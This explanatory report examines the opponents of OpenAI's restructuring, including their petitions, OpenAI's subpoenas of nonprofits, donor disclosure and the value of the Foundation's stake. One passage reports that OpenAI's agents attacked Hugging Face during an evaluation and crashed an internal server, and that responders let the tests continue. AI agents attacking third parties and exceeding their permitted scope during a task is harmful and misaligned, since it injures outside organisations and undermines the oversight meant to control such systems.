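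Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed first, along with staff of Encode and of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Ten former OpenAI staff signed in total, as did three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) and several prominent scholars of corporate law, including Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard. Their names made it hard to dismiss the legal argument as mere fear of AI.

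In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said the final restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan. The group had won the mission-only rule for safety decisions but lost the caps on profit and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, which it described as a "poignant loss". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Those rights now include AGI. The promise to stop and assist remains in a weaker form. The agreement makes the PBC adopt the Charter, but the group pointed out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would legally bind the company.

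The group was surprisingly hopeful about supervision by the state. The attorneys general now have less to supervise, because the nonprofit controls less. But PBC executives must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Previously the attorneys general could intervene but had no regular meetings.

The November statement also set tests for the following year, such as an independent chief executive for the nonprofit and a properly staffed safety committee. By September 2026, OpenAI had not done well on them, according to an update by Not For Private Gain (2026). The Foundation still had no chief executive, and although it had hired people to give away money, there was no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. The best news came from Musk's trial, where Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, testified that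 the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation on June 27, weeks before the attack became public, and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. The group did not know whether anyone had told the committee. It asked OpenAI to answer this in the first annual report on its mission, which the October 2025 agreement requires, and to say whether the committee would keep its rights after a stock market listing.

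### EyesOnOpenAI's petition, letter and report card

EyesOnOpenAI's first concern was OpenAI's charitable assets. The coalition first appealed to Bonta in January 2025 and filed its formal petition on April 9. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists some of the signatories, including large foundations such as the California Endowment, unions such as the Teamsters' California council, and civic groups such as LatinoProsperity and Color of Change. Most of them do not specialize in AI.

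The California nonprofits asked Bonta to halt the restructuring until he had determined the full market value of OpenAI's charitable assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, conceded that being a nonprofit "may no longer suit OpenAI", but he believed the company could not keep the charity's wealth if it gave up that status.

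In the 1990s, when nonprofit health care providers in California became for-profit companies, the state's attorneys general made sure that the charitable value went to new foundations. The California Wellness Foundation, which signed the petition, was created by the conversion of HealthNet. This precedent is the strongest part of the coalition's case, because it offered Bonta a remedy that his office understood and that did not require him to judge whether OpenAI's models were safe.

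It fits OpenAI imperfectly, though. The petitioners spoke of up to $300 billion in charitable assets, but that was the valuation of the whole company, in which investors and employees also had large claims. The nonprofit's share depended partly on the undisclosed profit caps. The petitioners therefore had good reason to demand an independent valuation, but not to assume its result. A skeptic might add that the petitioners were foundations and nonprofits asking for money to go to organizations like themselves, although the announcement did not name any recipients.

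Bonta did not order the transfer. OpenAI's reversal in May 2025, which kept the nonprofit in control, weakened the comparison with the health care conversions. The October 2025 agreement left the nonprofit's stake with OpenAI's own Foundation. The coalition still counts itself among the "driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's reversal.

During the second week of Musk's trial, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced another letter to Bonta, which drew on new material from the trial. The letter argued that OpenAI might have withheld important facts from him before he agreed to the deal. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, and questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also said the trial record showed leaders judging the company's structure by what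 they personally stood to gain.

Its demands were now more modest. It wanted a third party to value the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, so that the Foundation would receive whatever it was owed. The coalition estimated those assets at $180 billion or more. It also wanted Bonta to review whether the Foundation's board was independent enough. The announcement lists "over 50" member organizations in one place and "more than 60" in another, so the coalition had probably grown since the petition. Bonta's lawsuit that November concerned the safety of OpenAI's models and addressed neither request.

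In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, in which they describe the May letter to Bonta as their own. It is a campaign document, and its introduction says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission before profit under the new structure. The report card judges OpenAI more harshly on safety than on board appointments, and points out that the company has dissolved four safety teams in about two years.

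The site's most specific criticism concerns conflicts of interest, and much of the evidence again came from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. The site calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone do not prove self-dealing, which depends on who took part in each decision and whether OpenAI paid a fair price, but an independent board is supposed to police such conflicts. By the time the site appeared, the House Oversight Committee had opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine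 Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

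## Where the opponents worked together and where they disagreed

OpenAI came to see its critics as parts of one campaign backed by Musk or another rival, and it suspected secret funding. Several of the critics did cooperate openly, but nobody has shown that Musk paid for the nonprofits' work against the restructuring.

### Shared supporters and a joint letter

The groups all argued from OpenAI's founding documents, so the people they had in common are better evidence of coordination than their similar arguments. Lawrence Lessig is the clearest link. CANI named him as a funder, and he filed the twelve former employees' brief in Musk's case. Less than two weeks later he signed the Not For Private Gain letter, as did five of the twelve, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The groups probably knew something of each other's plans. Still, Lessig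 did all of this under his own name, and his clients were the former employees, not Musk.

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed the letter, and CANI's own spokesperson said both supported the group. Their signatures make the claim plausible but don't confirm it, since a person can oppose the restructuring without backing CANI's bill. Hinton distanced himself from Musk's effort, saying in a statement carried by NBC DFW that he was happy to see an attempt to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

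The opponents' clearest joint action was an open letter on August 4, 2025, in which more than 100 people and groups asked OpenAI seven questions. Encode (2025) named three organizers: Not For Private Gain, EyesOnOpenAI, and the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The questions included whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, what would happen to the caps on profit, and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts. Hinton, Russell, Lessig, and the San Francisco Foundation signed. Encode's announcement does not mention CANI, but it lists only some of the signatories.

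The organizers wanted different things from the restructuring, but they all needed the same information, which probably explains why they could agree on a list of questions. That May, Not For Private Gain had said that it was "independent of other groups" and had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors. By August it was less independent of other groups, though that has no bearing on its statement about money.

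EyesOnOpenAI also used evidence from Musk's trial in May 2026, but this is a weaker sign of cooperation because the coalition could cite what came out in open court without speaking to his lawyers.

### OpenAI's case for a hidden sponsor

In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI accused Musk of using "every tool available" to harm the company. Five weeks later, its lawyers extended the charge to others in a letter to Bonta. The letter was supposed to answer the California nonprofits, but it named Musk nearly twenty times, as Lovely (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing members of the nonprofits' coalition, proposing a partnership built on trust. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, sent Lovely both documents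 and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

OpenAI suspected a connection between CANI and Musk's car company because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

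Encode had more substantial connections. It filed a brief on Musk's side and, according to a report carried by MEXC, received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, where Musk is an adviser. That role does not make Musk a donor to Encode. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

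OpenAI also pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at its competitor Anthropic. One of them was Todor Markov, who had attacked Altman's integrity. He said in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, so any financial motive he had would seem to favor OpenAI.

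### The subpoenas

OpenAI then used Musk's lawsuit to look for proof. As a party to the suit, it could demand documents from people outside the case, and by mid-October 2025 it had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists CANI, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the campaign group Ekō. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project.

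Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine demands OpenAI had made of Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned whether Musk had helped found Encode, given it money or had a part in the August letter, and whether Encode had dealt with him, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI. Another concerned bids for OpenAI.

The remaining three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's donors, with dates and amounts, everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance and any change to it, and everything it had on SB 53, a California bill on AI safety disclosures. Encode supported the bill, and legislators were still debating it when the subpoena arrived in August. The subpoena to The Midas Project left out the bill but included the donors and the governance documents. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston,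 said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because the group had been quick to side with Musk, which he found strange for a safety group, and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were involved. He called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers normally negotiate to narrow a demand for "all" documents.

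Kwon had a point about Encode, which had chosen to enter the case. OpenAI was also accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment, so proof that he was paying its critics would have been relevant. That justified asking Encode about Musk, but not demanding everything it had written about a state bill. The justification was even weaker for the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that the group had run campaigns "backing" Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but this treats agreement with Musk as a reason for suspicion.

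Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode formally refused to hand over documents and heard nothing more. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, also objected, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

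*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29, 2025, a federal magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI must wait to demand more evidence about Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it. No ruling is known to have forced a nonprofit to name its donors. In October Kwon said that the time for gathering evidence was over and most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered". The subpoenas left OpenAI with no evidence it could show publicly to support its suspicion, but they did not disprove it, since Encode refused some of the requests outright.

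### The letter of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's case, Kwon asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI had better evidence this time, but it concerned two billionaires, Musk and Zuckerberg. The New Yorker had just reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. Court documents had also shown that Musk texted Zuckerberg in 2025 to ask whether he was open to bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property "with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested a phone call, according to Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’*.

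Someone who pays intermediaries to collect damaging material on Altman might also pay an advocacy group, so the suspicion about the nonprofits was not unreasonable. But the intermediaries were spreading personal allegations, which is very different from petitioning for a valuation of charitable assets, and a text from Musk to Zuckerberg is not evidence about CANI. Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Bonta's office told the Sacramento Bee only that it was reviewing the request.

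### Is the charity's main asset control or money?

The opponents wanted different things on the central question, which is a further reason to doubt that anyone was directing them. EyesOnOpenAI's petition focused mainly on getting fair value for the nonprofit's assets, while Not For Private Gain focused mainly on who would control AGI.

The coalition's April 2025 figure of "up to $300 billion" was the value of the whole company, of which a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion when it completed the restructuring in October 2025, so a 26% stake was worth $130 billion. For the stake alone to be worth $300 billion, the company would have to be worth about $1.15 trillion.

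In December 2026 the New York Times reported a higher figure, $167 billion, from the Foundation's tax filing. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the total consists of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, apparently the warrant from the October 2025 agreement. The filing gives values as of December 31, 2025, so the figure was nearly a year old when the Times reported it. If the Foundation still held 26% of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion. In that case, about $27 billion of the $37 billion increase over the October figure comes from counting the rights, and only $10 billion from a higher valuation.

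None of these sums addresses the objection in Not For Private Gain, because the nonprofit could be rich without having power, or have power without being rich. If the Foundation's stake were worth $1.3 trillion but it had no special shares and no safety committee, it could fund an enormous amount of medical research but couldn't delay a dangerous model by even a day. It could still halt the release and dismiss the directors if it kept those powers and its stake were worth nothing. A higher price for control would not solve this either, since the market price reflects what a buyer could earn with that control, while the charity is supposed to use it for people who will never be shareholders.

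The coalition reasonably replies that control does little for the public if the company's own directors exercise it. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) quotes Aguilar asking whether the Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Money in an independent charity would at least be out of the company's reach.

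Even the Foundation's money is less available than its size suggests. It is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that makes most large private foundations pay out 5% of their assets a year. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, though it held the new stake for only the last two months. In March 2026 OpenAI announced spending of $1 billion a year on Alzheimer's research and other causes, still less than 1% of the $130 billion.

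The two positions partly overlapped. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the coalition also wanted its proposed independent nonprofit to monitor OpenAI's business and enforce oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted OpenAI's nonprofit both to get the highest possible price for its control and to protect its rights to AGI.

An independent valuation that included the old profit caps would show whether the charity got a fair price. Judging what the charity's control is worth would require the safety committee's records, especially of any case in which the committee delayed something profitable that the company's managers wanted to do. If there are several such cases, Not For Private Gain was right to put control first. The coalition's doubts look better founded if the committee never heard of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Some of the disagreement would remain whatever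 the evidence showed, because no record can settle how much charity would make up for a less safe AGI.

### Should the deal have been stopped, conditioned or reversed?

The demands also changed over time, as the opponents adjusted to what OpenAI had already done.

| Opponent | Before the October 2025 agreement | Afterward | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Halt the restructuring | Dismantle the for-profit structure, remove Altman, pay damages to the charity | A federal court |
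| Not For Private Gain | Stop it; from May 2025, add binding safeguards to the new plan | Make the Foundation and its safety committee work as promised | The attorneys general |
| EyesOnOpenAI | Halt it until the assets have been valued and moved to independent nonprofits | Value the assets again and review the board's independence | California's attorney general |
| CANI | Ban such conversions by law | Create a state board to supervise OpenAI; the first draft allowed reversal | The legislature, then the voters |

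Not For Private Gain moved fastest. Within weeks of OpenAI's retreat in May 2025, it proposed specific safeguards, such as a guarantee in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that the mission comes before profit. By proposing improvements, it accepted that the deal might go ahead, but it was still critical of the revised plan. Tyler Whitmer, one of its leaders, told Lovely that the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry" from its direct control of the old company.

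Reversing the restructuring became harder to defend after October 2025, when Microsoft held 27% of the new company and other investors held shares without the old caps. It would have meant taking those stakes back and spending years in litigation over compensation. The argument for trying anyway is that OpenAI would set a bad precedent. Aguilar warned that if it succeeded without real accountability, founders would learn to treat a nonprofit as a "temporary convenience" that attracts talent and trust and can be cashed out once it becomes valuable. That is a serious worry, though strict conditions on the restructuring would also make OpenAI's example less attractive to founders.

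EyesOnOpenAI suspects that Bonta did not know the important facts when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. His office could check by comparing what OpenAI gave it in 2025 with the exhibits from Musk's trial. A significant omission would justify reopening the deal. If there was none, the deal is better judged by whether OpenAI obeys the conditions when doing so is expensive.

### Who should decide?

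A court can force people to testify, which is how the public learned of the Microsoft executives' texts and Zico Kolter's account of his committee. But a court can decide only the questions the parties are entitled to raise. Gonzalez Rogers would not even accept the former employees' brief, because its factual claims did not help her with the legal issues she was then deciding.

An attorney general can act without having been personally harmed and can bargain over terms that no judge would write, such as who may sit on a safety committee. But the public sees only the agreement, not the evidence behind it. CANI's proposed statute would have fixed that in principle, because it would also have bound later attorneys general and applied to later charities that build something valuable. In practice, CANI asked legislators, and then voters, to settle technical questions of corporate control that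 two attorneys general had spent a year on.

The files of those two offices would help most to settle this, especially the analysis by Moelis, the bank that Jennings hired. If they show that the states had a strong legal case but accepted weak terms, CANI was right that enforcement should not depend on one official's judgment. If the case was weak, Bonta and Jennings probably got more by negotiating than they would have won in a lawsuit.

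### Was Musk an ally or a liability?

The opponents disagreed about Musk. Encode supported his request for an injunction, while Hinton was glad to be part of an effort separate from Musk's. CANI denied any tie to him and later asked him for money. Mowshowitz thought many of Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI had no legal merit but made an exception for the challenge to the restructuring.

Musk was useful to the other opponents in ways that no small nonprofit could match, because he could pay for years of litigation and his bid put a high price on the nonprofit's assets. But he also competed with OpenAI, so the company could dismiss other opponents by linking them to a rival. Without his lawsuit, OpenAI would have had no case in which to subpoena the San Francisco Foundation. Bonta's office had also distanced itself from Musk by declining to join his case.

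Musk was probably more useful to the groups that wanted the charity to get a better price than to those trying to persuade officials that they were acting for the public. Minutes of OpenAI's board from February to May 2025 would show whether his bid pushed the directors toward keeping nonprofit control. The attorneys general could say whether his involvement made them take the other critics less seriously.

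### Must an advocacy group name its donors?

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, said that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them, and that the public should know if their backers own shares in competitors. The criticism is partly fair in CANI's case, because the public still doesn't know all of its funders or how much they gave.

Some people who worry about AI safety also criticize their own side for not naming its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a political group that wants more openness from AI companies, for passing at least $5.5 million to campaign committees without naming the donors. CANI likewise wanted OpenAI to answer to the public, so it is poorly placed to argue that its own backers should stay private.

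Whether a group should disclose its donors is a separate question from whether a company may force it to. Mowshowitz objects that demanding the names of all of Encode's donors violates its freedom of association, and cites a 2021 case that Bonta's office lost. The Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must report their major donors to the attorney general, partly because people may stop giving to unpopular causes if their names get out. That danger is greater when a company worth $500 billion is asking a group with three full-time employees.

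OpenAI could have asked each group for a sworn statement on whether Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them had given it money, without asking about other donors. That would have met most of OpenAI's legitimate interest. For CANI, a full list of donors and amounts would settle the question. Its tax returns probably won't, because the public version normally shows how much a nonprofit raised but not who gave it.
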